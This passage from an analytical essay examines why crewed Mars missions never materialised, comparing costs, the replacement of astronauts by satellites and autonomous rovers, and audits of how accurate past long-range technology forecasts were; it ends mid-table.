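The two kinds of explanation can be hard to tell apart, as with the nuclear engines that the 1969 plan relied on. American engineers ran reactor engines successfully on test stands in Nevada in the 1960s, but the government ended the work in 1973, when it no longer had a Mars mission that would use them. No spacecraft has ever flown with a nuclear engine, so the cancellation can be mistaken for a technical failure.

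Other problems were harder than the early designers knew. The heaviest object landed on Mars is NASA's Perseverance rover, at about one tonne, while designs for crewed landers start at around 20. Parachutes cannot slow a craft that heavy in such thin air, so it would have to fire its engines into the oncoming air while still moving at supersonic speed. Nobody had shown that this worked until SpaceX began bringing back its boosters in the 2010s.

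Radiation does not rule out a trip to Mars, but somebody would have to accept the risk. Measurements made during the Curiosity rover's flight to Mars in 2011 and 2012 imply a dose of about 0.66 sieverts for the quickest practical round trip, not counting time on the surface. NASA set its career limit for an astronaut at 0.6 sieverts to keep the added lifetime risk of dying from cancer to about 3 percent. The Apollo crews took much larger risks of sudden death. Politicians have become less tolerant of such risks since then, and Logsdon thinks the near-loss of Apollo 13 in 1970 made Nixon warier of further flights.

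Weightlessness has proved less harmful than some doctors feared. The Russian physician Valeri Polyakov spent 437 days in orbit in 1994 and 1995, much longer than the outward journey to Mars, and walked unaided after landing. Life support is still a weak point. Crews on the International Space Station recycle nearly all their water, but they depend on cargo ships for spare parts, and no cargo ship could reach a crew halfway to Mars.

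These engineering difficulties would probably have delayed a landing planned for 1982, perhaps by many years, and they add to the price. But nobody got far enough to be stopped by them. They matter more for anyone who wants to go and has money to spend, which since about 2016 has mainly meant SpaceX.

### The Shuttle and the station

Logsdon describes the Shuttle, and the space station that NASA always meant it to serve, as two expensive "mortgages" on the agency's budget. For four decades NASA had to pay for them out of a shrinking share of federal money, which left little for exploration. The end of Saturn V production also meant that any later expedition would have to begin by developing a new heavy rocket.

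The Shuttle cannot be the original cause, because Nixon rejected Mars two years before he approved the Shuttle. He wanted to keep astronauts flying without promising to send them anywhere, and the Shuttle suited that purpose. Low had recommended it to him because it required no great goal.

If the Shuttle had been holding Mars back, its retirement in 2011 should have freed the money. Instead, Congress told NASA to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System, using Shuttle contracts and parts where it could, and to finish a capsule called Orion. Dreier reports that by 2019 the rocket, the capsule and their ground equipment cost about $5 billion a year. Neither the rocket nor the capsule had yet carried anyone. The space station continued as well. This is good evidence that institutions prolong their existing programmes, but that tendency better explains why the refusal of 1970 lasted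 so long than why it happened.

### Artemis and the Mars plans of late 2026

Artemis is NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first people to make the trip since 1972. NASA had planned to land the next flight, Artemis III, on the Moon. According to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026), its crew will instead practise docking in Earth orbit in the summer of 2027, using two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin. The landing is now due on Artemis IV in 2028.

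Dreier projects that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by that landing, a little over a third of what Apollo had cost by its first landing. He counts from December 2017, when President Trump made the Moon the centre of space policy, which excludes earlier work on Orion and the rocket. Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and reached about $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars, while Artemis received about the same amount every year, regardless of difficulties. NASA also has about 14,000 civil servants, the fewest since before Kennedy's 1961 speech, after one in five left in 2025.

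NASA has recently begun to hurry. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, says the reason is a "new space race" against China, which aims to put people on the Moon by 2030. The political explanation would predict both the hurry and the choice of the Moon, since that is where China is going.

Neither the United States nor China has a funded programme to send a crew to Mars. President Trump spoke of sending people there in his inaugural address in January 2025, and Mars remains NASA's long-range goal, but the agency has money for a robotic relay satellite instead. Dreier (2026), in the monthly newsletter *The Space Advocate*, wondered whose signals the satellite would relay now that SpaceX has turned to the Moon. China plans to launch a robotic mission around 2028 to bring back Martian rock. In 2021 the head of its main rocket institute outlined a series of crewed flights beginning in 2033, but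 the Chinese government has not adopted that schedule.

SpaceX has pushed its dates back the furthest. Elon Musk, who founded the company to settle Mars, said in 2017 that he hoped to send the first crew in 2024. In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes him as saying that a lunar city might take less than ten years, "whereas Mars would take 20+ years". Work towards Mars would resume in five to seven years, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*.

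In early December Musk said he hoped that Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, would land on Mars in five or six years. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that the first ship to land would carry no crew, for safety. Good launch opportunities come only about every 26 months, so even if that landing succeeded in 2031, a crew could hardly leave before 2033.

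How soon a crew can go to Mars depends on engineering that is still unfinished. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, and SpaceX cut the flight short for safety. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reported two weeks later that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly its planned missions to the Moon and Mars. Before leaving for Mars, a Starship must take on propellant from a series of tankers in orbit.

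Scientific American suggests that, besides engineering, SpaceX's merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, and a scheme for up to a million data centres in orbit contributed to the change of plan. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) describes the proposed lunar city as a manufacturing base for AI satellites, with an electromagnetic launcher to send them into space. Even SpaceX, the company most committed to Mars, has put a project with possible paying customers ahead of going there.

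### What cheaper launches have paid for

If price was the main obstacle to Mars, a large fall in the price of reaching orbit should have made people more willing to go. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), its share prospectus, cites NASA's estimate that the first Falcon 9 in 2010 cut the cost from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram to about $2,700, a drop of 85 percent.

Satellites account for nearly all the growth that followed. By March 2026, SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink communication satellites in orbit, around three-quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites, and 10.3 million subscribers. In 2025 its communications business, mostly Starlink, brought in $11.4 billion, while launches for customers, including crewed flights for NASA, brought in $4.1 billion. Its Dragon capsule has carried 78 crew members since 2020, all to Earth orbit. SpaceX says satellite internet was an old idea that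 high launch costs had made uneconomic. Many people already wanted internet access, and cheaper rockets made it possible to sell it to them from space.

Launch is also only part of the cost of an expedition. Rockets took $118 billion of Apollo's $309 billion, or 38 percent, so the program would still have cost nearly $200 billion if they had been free. NASA's studies of Mars missions have typically assumed that something like 1,000 tonnes must go into Earth orbit. Launching that much would cost about $18.5 billion at the old average price and about $2.7 billion at the Falcon 9 price. The saving of nearly $16 billion is small beside the hundreds of billions in NASA's 1989 estimates. Cheap launches could save more indirectly, since engineers with less need to limit weight can use heavier, simpler parts and pack more shielding and spares.

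SpaceX's estimates of its future markets support the same conclusion. They total $28.5 trillion, with $26.5 trillion in AI, $1.6 trillion in communications and $370 billion in space. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, warns that companies selling shares are notoriously optimistic about such totals, but the estimates do show where SpaceX wants investors to expect the money. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) lists tourism, manufacturing in orbit and asteroid mining as the future space markets that the company named. SpaceX's examples of what Starship delays would put at risk were new satellites, mobile connections and computing in orbit.

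The company also told investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, as Wang (2026) reported for Reuters. Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what its managers expect.

In June, Fortune (2026) described SpaceX as a Mars company whose other businesses are infrastructure for the trip. SpaceX's board will give Musk a billion extra shares only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars, according to an earlier report by Fortune (2026). This is strong evidence that Musk wants SpaceX to go to Mars, but no customer has yet offered to pay the company enough to cover the cost of a journey.

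A founder with a profitable business may be able to fund a Mars rocket from its profits. Starlink and its related services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, and SpaceX spent $3 billion that year on developing Starship. If Starship ever takes people to Mars, internet subscribers will have paid for much of its development. AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) reports that Starship carried a batch of new Starlink satellites on its first flight to orbit.

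## How uncrewed machines took over work planned for astronauts

Premise 2 also includes the claim that uncrewed machines did the useful work in space more cheaply than people could. Satellites and probes now do several jobs that planners in the 1940s and 1950s intended for crews.

The planners had good reasons to want a person aboard. Electronic equipment used vacuum tubes that burned out, cameras used film that somebody had to change, and a powerful computer filled a room. An astronaut could fix a fault, aim an instrument and notice something odd. Faget and Purser had these abilities in mind when they called man a sensor, computer and decision-maker. They proposed that a space station's crew do astronomy, weather research and mapping. The crew would also help develop communication satellites that needed no maintenance, leaving less work for later crews.

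Faget and Purser conceded that a crew flying past Mars could take measurements that were "in many ways no better" than those of a sophisticated probe. The Task Force on Space (1969), the group under Charles Townes that advised Nixon, had the same doubt about crews in orbit and concluded that man did not yet "pay his way" in space. The main reason was the cost of getting people there and keeping them alive, but the group also noted that computers and remote controls were replacing people in complex equipment on Earth. It hoped crews would eventually justify their expense by assembling and repairing large structures. Meanwhile, it advised NASA to look for the best place for people in the whole system, "on the ground as well as in space", and people ended up on the ground for most of the jobs described below.

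### Relaying calls and watching the weather

Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of relay stations in Wireless World (1945), a British radio magazine. Three stations would circle 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, where an orbit takes 24 hours and a station stays above one spot. Each would have laboratories and living quarters for a crew "relieved and provisioned by a regular rocket service". Clarke supposed that somebody might build such a station for science, and suggested adding radio equipment to it.

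He knew that machines could transmit from orbit without a crew, since he expected radio-controlled rockets to send back scientific data before anyone flew. But nobody had yet invented the transistor, and he thought crews would have to replace worn-out vacuum tubes, according to CBS News. He calculated that a broadcast to half the globe would take only about 1.2 kilowatts, and perhaps as little as 50 watts. Once engineers had parts that lasted for years, they could fit such a transmitter into a small satellite instead of a crewed station.

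Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a history published by NASA, describes how John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated the value of a relay satellite in the mid-1950s. The first transatlantic telephone cable would carry 36 calls at once and cost $30 million to $50 million. Pierce thought a satellite could carry 1,000 calls, about 28 times as many, which would make it worth about $1 billion at the cable's price per call. In 1965 Early Bird, the first commercial communication satellite, offered almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at almost a tenth of the price. It had no crewed competitor because nobody had built any of Clarke's stations.

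Early Bird was a simple satellite that spun to keep itself steady. The US military had already tried to build a more sophisticated one, Advent, which would keep its antenna pointed at the Earth. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1962 because it was too complex and expensive and lacked a reliable rocket. By the 1990s, however, the company that had built the early spinning satellites was selling ones that looked much like Advent. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, laid in 1988, ended satellites' price advantage for telephone calls between two fixed points.

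In 1952, von Braun and his colleagues proposed a space station whose jobs included watching the weather. According to Brandt-Erichsen's review of *Across the Space Frontier*, the book that described the station, it was to be a wheel about 75 metres across with a crew of 80. Its designers expected it to cost $4 billion and to be possible by 1963, with a supply rocket every three days.

NASA launched the first successful weather satellite, TIROS-1, in April 1960. It weighed about 120 kilograms and carried two television cameras. It worked for only 78 days but sent back more than 19,000 usable pictures, according to NOAA's *Celebrating 60 Years of the World's First Weather Satellite* (2020). Meteorologists studied the pictures on the ground, where housing them cost far less than it would have in von Braun's wheel-shaped space station.

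Von Braun also wanted an automated telescope in orbit, but he thought astronauts would have to visit it to change the film. According to an essay from Project Syndicate, sensors that turn light into electronic signals made those visits unnecessary, and integrated circuits removed the need for repair visits to communication satellites. The planners foresaw most of the jobs, but not how fast electronics would improve.

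### The Manned Orbiting Laboratory

The managers of the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL), a US Air Force programme, estimated the cost of the same spy camera with and without a crew. The programme's stated purpose was to learn what military crews could do in space, but MOL was secretly a reconnaissance satellite from which two men at a time would photograph the Soviet Union for 30 days or more.

When President Johnson approved the programme in August 1965, only a crew seemed able to operate the camera. Each photograph covered a circle about 2.4 kilometres across, while the satellite moved more than six kilometres a second. An operator had to aim to within 600 metres, track the target to prevent blurring, and keep the camera in focus.

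Engineers then developed automatic devices for all three tasks, and managers added uncrewed flights to the plan. Within two and a half years, the number of crewed flights fell from six to three, according to The Space Review. Donald Hornig, whose panel had questioned the scientific case for astronauts in 1960, was among the supporters of the uncrewed flights.

In the spring of 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird compared the two versions in a memo to President Nixon, the Department of Defense's *MOL* (1969):

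| | Crewed | Uncrewed |
|---|---|---|
| Days in orbit per flight | 42 | 45 |
| Priority targets per day | 95 | 80 |
| Targets per flight (days × targets) | 3,990 | 3,600 |
| Cost per launch | $130–140 million | $70 million |
| Cost per significant target | $35,000 | $19,000 |

The uncrewed version would photograph about 10 percent fewer targets per flight but cost about half as much. It needed no life support, could use a cheaper rocket, and would drop its film to Earth in capsules.

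Laird granted that astronauts would do some things better, such as seeing which targets were free of cloud, spotting unusual activity and choosing between colour and black-and-white film. He expected their pictures to be about 10 percent sharper on average. Advisers writing in June in the Department of the Air Force's *MOL Decision* (1969) added that a crew would take several times as many photographs of urgent targets. They still recommended the uncrewed version because they judged it could "do the essential job", and Laird "reluctantly" reached the same conclusion.

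The programme's estimated total cost had also risen from $1.5 billion to about $3.1 billion, and its first crewed launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1972. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs American spy satellites, and its *MOL Program Background* (1969) attributes at least half of the delay and extra cost since 1966 to underfunding. MOL had launched no crew when the government cancelled it on 10 June 1969, less than six weeks before the first Moon landing. NRO's *History of MOL* puts the final spending at $1.56 billion and lists the Vietnam War, Apollo, overlap with NASA's work and better uncrewed satellites as causes of the cancellation.

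Budget pressure therefore forced the choice, and automation made it possible to drop the crew without giving up the photographs. Day notes in *The hour of the wolf* that the government did not build the uncrewed version of the MOL camera system, so the cost of $19,000 per target was only ever an estimate. The advisers who had recommended cancelling the crewed part also wanted a satellite that would radio its pictures down immediately. The first American satellite to do this flew in December 1976, and it reduced the crew's advantage in photographing urgent targets.

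The Soviet Union did put military observers in orbit, aboard the reconnaissance stations Salyut 3 and Salyut 5, between 1974 and 1977. It then gave up crewed reconnaissance stations too and relied on uncrewed satellites.

### What a crew on Mars would have to add

Planetary science is harder to compare because no crew has done any beyond the Moon. TechSpot compares the Perseverance rover, which cost about $2.7 billion, with a crewed Mars mission, which it puts at $100 billion or more. By those figures, a crew would have to produce at least roughly 37 times as much value as the rover to match its value per dollar.

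The Planetary Society's *Cost of Perseverance* lists the rover's costs as $2.2 billion for the spacecraft, $243 million for the launch and about $300 million for the first two years of operations. Contracts to keep it working have since cost about $90 million a year, based on the 2025 figure in the Society's *Mars Perseverance Rover (Mars 2020)*, which brings the total to about $3.1 billion by late 2026. Spirit and Opportunity cost much less, at $1.08 billion together, including 15 years of operations, according to the Society's *Cost of the Mars Exploration Rovers*.

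The $100 billion for a crew is much less certain. Linck, Crane and colleagues (2019) made the most careful independent estimate in *Evaluation of a Human Mission to Mars by 2033*, a study that Congress required. They put a crewed flight to Mars orbit, without a landing, at $120.6 billion in 2017 dollars, including $33.7 billion that NASA had already spent on its rocket and capsule. If NASA was going to pay for the rocket, the capsule and a station near the Moon anyway, the Mars flight would add only $45 billion.

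*NASA's Plans for Human Exploration Beyond Low Earth Orbit*, a 2017 audit by NASA's inspector general, cites projected spending of more than $210 billion by 2033 on human exploration to Mars.

McNutt (2017) reached a much higher figure by scaling up from the International Space Station, which weighs 420 tonnes and cost $150 billion. He assumed a 400-tonne ship with nuclear engines that had to change its speed by 10 kilometres a second. The rocket equation gives the mass that must start from Earth orbit:

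starting mass = final mass × e^(Δv / (g × Isp))

Here Δv is the change in speed, g is gravitational acceleration at the Earth's surface, and Isp measures the engine's efficiency, which McNutt put at 850 seconds. The exponential comes to about 3.3, so the ship and its propellant weigh about 1,300 tonnes. That is three times the station's mass, which implies a cost of roughly $500 billion. McNutt thought that nuclear equipment and unexpected expenses could bring the total to $1 trillion. But about 900 of the 1,300 tonnes are propellant, which should cost far less per tonne than laboratories and living quarters, so the method probably overestimates the cost. A NASA paper, *Humans to Mars Will Cost About "Half a Trillion Dollars"*, nevertheless found that half a trillion was consistent with most past estimates.

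| Estimate for crewed flight | What it covers | Cost | Multiple of Perseverance's $2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linck and colleagues, added cost | Mars orbit, no landing | $45 billion | 17 |
| Linck and colleagues, full cost | Mars orbit, no landing | $120.6 billion | 44 |
| NASA OIG | Human exploration to Mars, to 2033 | Over $210 billion | Over 77 |
| McNutt | A first, brief landing | $500 billion to $1 trillion | 183 to 367 |

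The estimates are in dollars of slightly different years, but this matters little compared with the differences between them. The figure of 37 is therefore too low for a landing, unless SpaceX or someone else makes the journey much cheaper than estimated here.

Comparing a crewed mission with Perseverance alone is not entirely fair, however, because a crew would bring rocks home. The rover has sealed samples that NASA and the European Space Agency planned to fetch with another robotic mission. A review board put the cost of that mission at $8 billion to $9.6 billion, according to Payload's *Independent Review Board Finds Mars Sample Return Unrealistic*. With the rover included, the robotic alternative would cost between $10.7 billion and $12.3 billion, and a crewed mission at $210 billion would cost 17 to 20 times as much. But Congress ended the joint project in January 2026, leaving 33 samples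 on Mars with no American or European plan to collect them, as Space Odyssey Hub reports. The United States was thus unwilling to pay even the roughly $10 billion needed to retrieve Martian rocks by robot.

### Where astronauts did better

Scientists who favour crews argue that people do much more per hour than robots do. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford made this case in his 2012 paper *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency*. Apollo crews spent less than two weeks on the Moon in total and brought back 382 kilograms of carefully chosen rock and soil, compared with about 0.3 kilograms from three Soviet robots combined. The last Apollo crew drove nearly 36 kilometres in three days, while Opportunity took nine years to cover the same distance on Mars. Steve Squyres, the chief scientist for Spirit and Opportunity, wrote that most of what a rover could do in a perfect day would take a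 person less than a minute.

Crawford also cited field trials suggesting that people would be ten to a hundred times as productive as robots controlled from Earth. That range allows a rough test of the break-even figures. *In a major new report, scientists build rationale for sending astronauts* describes a committee's preferred plan for Mars, with a first landing of 30 days and a later stay of 300. At Crawford's rates, 330 days of human work would equal 3,300 to 33,000 rover-days. Perseverance had worked for about 2,100 days by early December 2026, so the two crews would do the work of 1.6 to 16 such rovers. If each crew split into two teams working separately, the upper figure would be about 31. That would exceed only the lowest multiple in the table, which does not include the cost of a landing.

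Counting rover-days leaves out work that a rover cannot do at any speed. NASA's InSight lander carried a heat probe designed to burrow up to five metres into Mars, but in 2019 the probe got stuck near the surface. Controllers gave up after trying to free it for almost two years. An astronaut could have moved the probe or dug it a hole. But people carry microbes that could contaminate the places where scientists most want to look for life.

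The Hubble Space Telescope is the best example of astronauts repairing a machine. Soon after its launch in 1990, astronomers found that its main mirror had the wrong shape and blurred its pictures. In December 1993, a Shuttle crew made five spacewalks to install corrective optics and a new camera. Four more crews had visited by 2009 to replace failed parts and install better instruments, and the telescope still works. NASA considered sending a robot for the last visit, but an expert committee doubted that one could be ready in time.

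The repairs were expensive, though. The Shuttle programme's 135 flights cost an average of about $1.5 billion each in 2010 dollars. At that rate, the five visits to Hubble cost more than $7 billion, several times what the telescope had cost to build. An extra flight cost much less than the average, so the repairs were a better bargain for a government that was already paying for the Shuttle. NASA designed Hubble for servicing by astronauts, but it later sent the James Webb telescope 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, much farther than any crewed spacecraft of the time could travel. Uncrewed spacecraft have also begun to service satellites. In 2020 one docked with a communication satellite that was running low on fuel and kept it in service for another five years.

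Public interest is another reason to send people. Whalen puts the audience for the first Moon landing at half a billion, and the biologist Kelly Weinersmith, quoted by TechSpot, points out that a human presence in space brings national prestige. Robots can attract public interest too. NASA's websites for the Pathfinder landing on Mars recorded 47 million hits on one day in July 1997. People can also enjoy watching astronauts without wanting to pay for another expedition. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that taxpayers should no longer fund human spaceflight and that it should be a privately funded adventure. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 11 percent of Americans said that sending astronauts to Mars should be a top priority for NASA, while 60 percent said the same of watching for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

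### How rovers came to drive themselves

The Early Bird satellite could be simple because relaying a signal requires no judgement. A rover has to avoid rocks and sand traps, and a radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover directly. Engineers had to design it to make some of a driver's decisions itself.

NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, travelled only about 100 metres in 1997. Controllers chose its route from pictures, and simple sensors helped it avoid obstacles. Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could map the ground ahead and choose a safe path, but it had to stop while its slow computer did the work. It drove 45 kilometres in 14 years and used this method to check only 2.4 of them.

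Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has an extra computer for processing images and can work out its path while moving. Its cameras take pairs of pictures from slightly different positions, and its software uses them to measure the height of the ground. The rover then checks possible paths for steep slopes and rocks that might strike its underside, picks the best one towards the goal, drives a short way and repeats the process.

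Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that Perseverance drove 17.7 kilometres during its first Martian year, and that its navigation software checked 88 percent of that distance. In one series of drives, the rover covered nearly 700 metres without a person reviewing the route. In June 2025 it drove 411 metres in a single day, a record for any Mars rover.

Software also makes some of the scientific choices. Since 2016 the Curiosity rover has used a program called AEGIS to choose rocks for its laser to analyse when nobody on Earth has had time to pick one. In early tests AEGIS hit the kind of rock scientists wanted 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent expected from blind aiming. The Ingenuity helicopter, which cost $85 million to build and operate for its planned month, had to fly itself because of the signal delay between Earth and Mars. It made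 72 flights in almost three years, until a bad landing damaged its rotors in January 2024.

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to plan drives of 210 and 246 metres for the Perseverance rover. The models analysed images from orbit and chose the points the rover should pass through. This planning took place on Earth, and engineers checked the commands in a simulation before sending them.

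In February 2026, the Perseverance rover began routinely using an upgrade that made it more independent. Previously, small errors in its position estimate added up during a long drive, and it sometimes had to stop until people on Earth worked out where it was. It can now compare its panorama with a map made from orbit and find its position to within about 25 centimetres in roughly two minutes.

People still decide where Perseverance goes, what it studies and which samples it keeps. Within those instructions, it makes thousands of driving decisions that planners in the 1960s would have left to an astronaut. A NASA mission due to launch in late 2028 will carry helicopters to scout landing sites for later crews, at a cost of more than $2 billion, according to Payload's *NASA Puts $2B Price Tag on Nuclear Mars Mission*.

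### What customers pay for in space

The Satellite Industry Association, an American trade group, put the world's space economy at $415 billion in 2024. The commercial satellite business accounted for $293 billion of that:

- $155 billion for equipment on the ground, including satellite navigation receivers and dishes
- $108 billion for services such as television and internet access
- $20 billion for building satellites
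- $9 billion for launching them

Nearly all of the other $122 billion was government spending, which includes most of the money for human spaceflight. Linck and colleagues note that about half of NASA's $20.7 billion budget in 2018, or about $10 billion, went to human spaceflight. There is demand for astronauts, but almost all of it comes from governments.

Private demand is tiny by comparison. Virgin Galactic, which sells short trips to the edge of space, had revenue of about $7 million in 2024 and stopped flying midway through that year to build a new vehicle. Longer trips to the International Space Station cost more than $50 million a seat, and several recent buyers have been governments sending their own astronauts. In January 2026, Blue Origin suspended its short tourist flights for at least two years to focus on its lunar work.

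## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

The failure of the Mars forecasts is notable only if other long-range forecasts did better. Several researchers have scored large collections of old forecasts, and their results give a rough idea of how often they come true and in which fields.

### How researchers score old forecasts

Researchers who audit forecasts use judgement at every step, when they collect old forecasts, decide what each one claimed, find out what happened and compare the two.

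In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to see how much anyone should rely on predictions ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many forecasts were too imprecise to judge and partly because evidence about the precise ones could be hard to find. Open Philanthropy also noted that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, though anyone can list a few old successes or failures.

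Vague wording makes it easier to grade forecasts generously, especially when forecasters grade their own. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. One was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66 percent of its 1990 level. Hines admitted this would not happen if trends at the time continued, but he rated it "on track". He gave the same rating to universal online voting in all advanced nations. Neither forecast had come true by 2025. Hines later put the accuracy of this work at about 67 percent.

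A score also means little without a baseline. A forecaster who gets half of a list of bold, detailed claims right has done well, but anyone can score higher by predicting the obvious. The ideal baseline, which hardly any audit has, would be a set of guesses that other informed people made about the same events at the same time.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In the best-known audit, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of experts which of the hundred "very likely" innovations listed in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* had arrived by the end of the century. The design's great strength was that Albright scored the whole list and so could not select only the hits or only the misses.

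The eight judges had backgrounds in industry and universities and worked independently, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). They gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

1. a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that might still happen
4. simply wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

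Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst marks to human hibernation (two entries), nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

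In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright also sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were correct. None of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, scored above 50 percent. Each field had only about eleven forecasts on average, so a few doubtful judgments about which ones were correct could change its score considerably, but the gap between computing and the other fields is large.

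Others have graded the forecasts in the same book and reached similar totals. Hines was surprised by Albright's low figure, so he regraded all hundred forecasts and tried to be strict. He found that 49 percent had clearly come true and another 25 percent were close.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considered two readings of this remark. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them had "a great likelihood" of arriving, which could be a chance of 65 to 90 percent each. On the second reading, they would have expected roughly 60 to 85 of those innovations to arrive.

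Muehlhauser preferred the stronger reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of five to one against, or 17 percent (1/6), to five to one in favour, or 83 percent (5/6). If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the hundred innovations on the main list must have had a chance above 83 percent.

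This assumes that the two ranges did not overlap, and Kahn and Wiener may not have been careful to keep them separate. They also denied that they wrote the book to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they were overconfident on either reading. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure. On the stronger reading, Kahn and Wiener were much worse calibrated than that.

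### Mullins's audit of 435 forecasts

The broadest audit, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covered predictions about population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. Open Philanthropy commissioned it and chose 17 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the 1964 RAND study and two NASA reports from the 1970s. Mullins and her colleagues at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of the documents and determined the outcomes of 435.

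A dictionary of terms kept the scoring consistent. It counted statements with "will", "should" or "likely" as predictions, but not those with "may" or "could", and it defined a "significant" increase as more than 15 percent. A forecast with a single date succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span on either side of that date. For example, an event predicted in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990.

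By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent.

| | Successes | Forecasts checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Field** | | | |
| Population | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |
| **Time ahead** | | | |
| 10 years | 16 | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 42 | 128 | 33% |
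| More than 20 years | 94 | 260 | 36% |
| **Method** | | | |
| Extending numerical trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Mullins also calculated how well a random guess would do. She assumed that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast t years ahead, the chance of success is then the width of the permitted window divided by 59:

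chance = (1 + 2 × 0.3 × t) / 59

Averaged over forecasts from 1 to 36 years ahead, this comes to 21 percent.

The formula casts doubt on the audit's finding that forecasts more than twenty years ahead were as accurate as ten-year ones. The permitted window grows with the length of the forecast, so a guess succeeds 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at thirty. The ten-year forecasts, at 34 percent, did almost three times as well as guessing, while those more than twenty years ahead, at 36 percent, did hardly better than guesses about events thirty years away. The baseline overstates how often guesses succeed, because it assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, and some, such as human hibernation, may never happen.

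Mullins's figures do not show that expert opinion beat guessing, although she concluded that all the methods did. For the statistical tests, she removed twelve forecasts with extreme errors, all of them failures. The experts then had a success rate of 17 percent, below the 21 percent for guesses. Her test did not prove that the experts were worse than guessing, but that does not mean they were better. With the removed forecasts restored in an appendix, the experts had 9 successes out of 61, which would be significantly worse than guessing by the usual standard.

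Almost all of these expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the results mainly show how accurate one document was. The auditors may have misread some of the forecasts they counted as failures. The RAND experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The auditors could think only of the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded an error of 42 years. The experts presumably knew about bazookas and meant something else.

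Mullins also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but she could measure the error only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. An event that has still not happened, such as a crewed landing on Mars, has no date to compare with the forecast. Including such cases would make forecasters look more optimistic. The expert forecasts that came true were too cautious, since the events happened about six years earlier than predicted on average.

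### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the predictions of people who had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports the work that the consultancy Arb Research did for him. The team used only the writers' non-fiction, and searched 475 files containing about a third of it.

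Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, summarised the scores for predictions at least thirty years ahead. Many of these had no date, so Arb gave them the author's average date. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. The last column covers predictions rated 4 or 5.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous | Share right out of all | Difficult ones: right / wrong |
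|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
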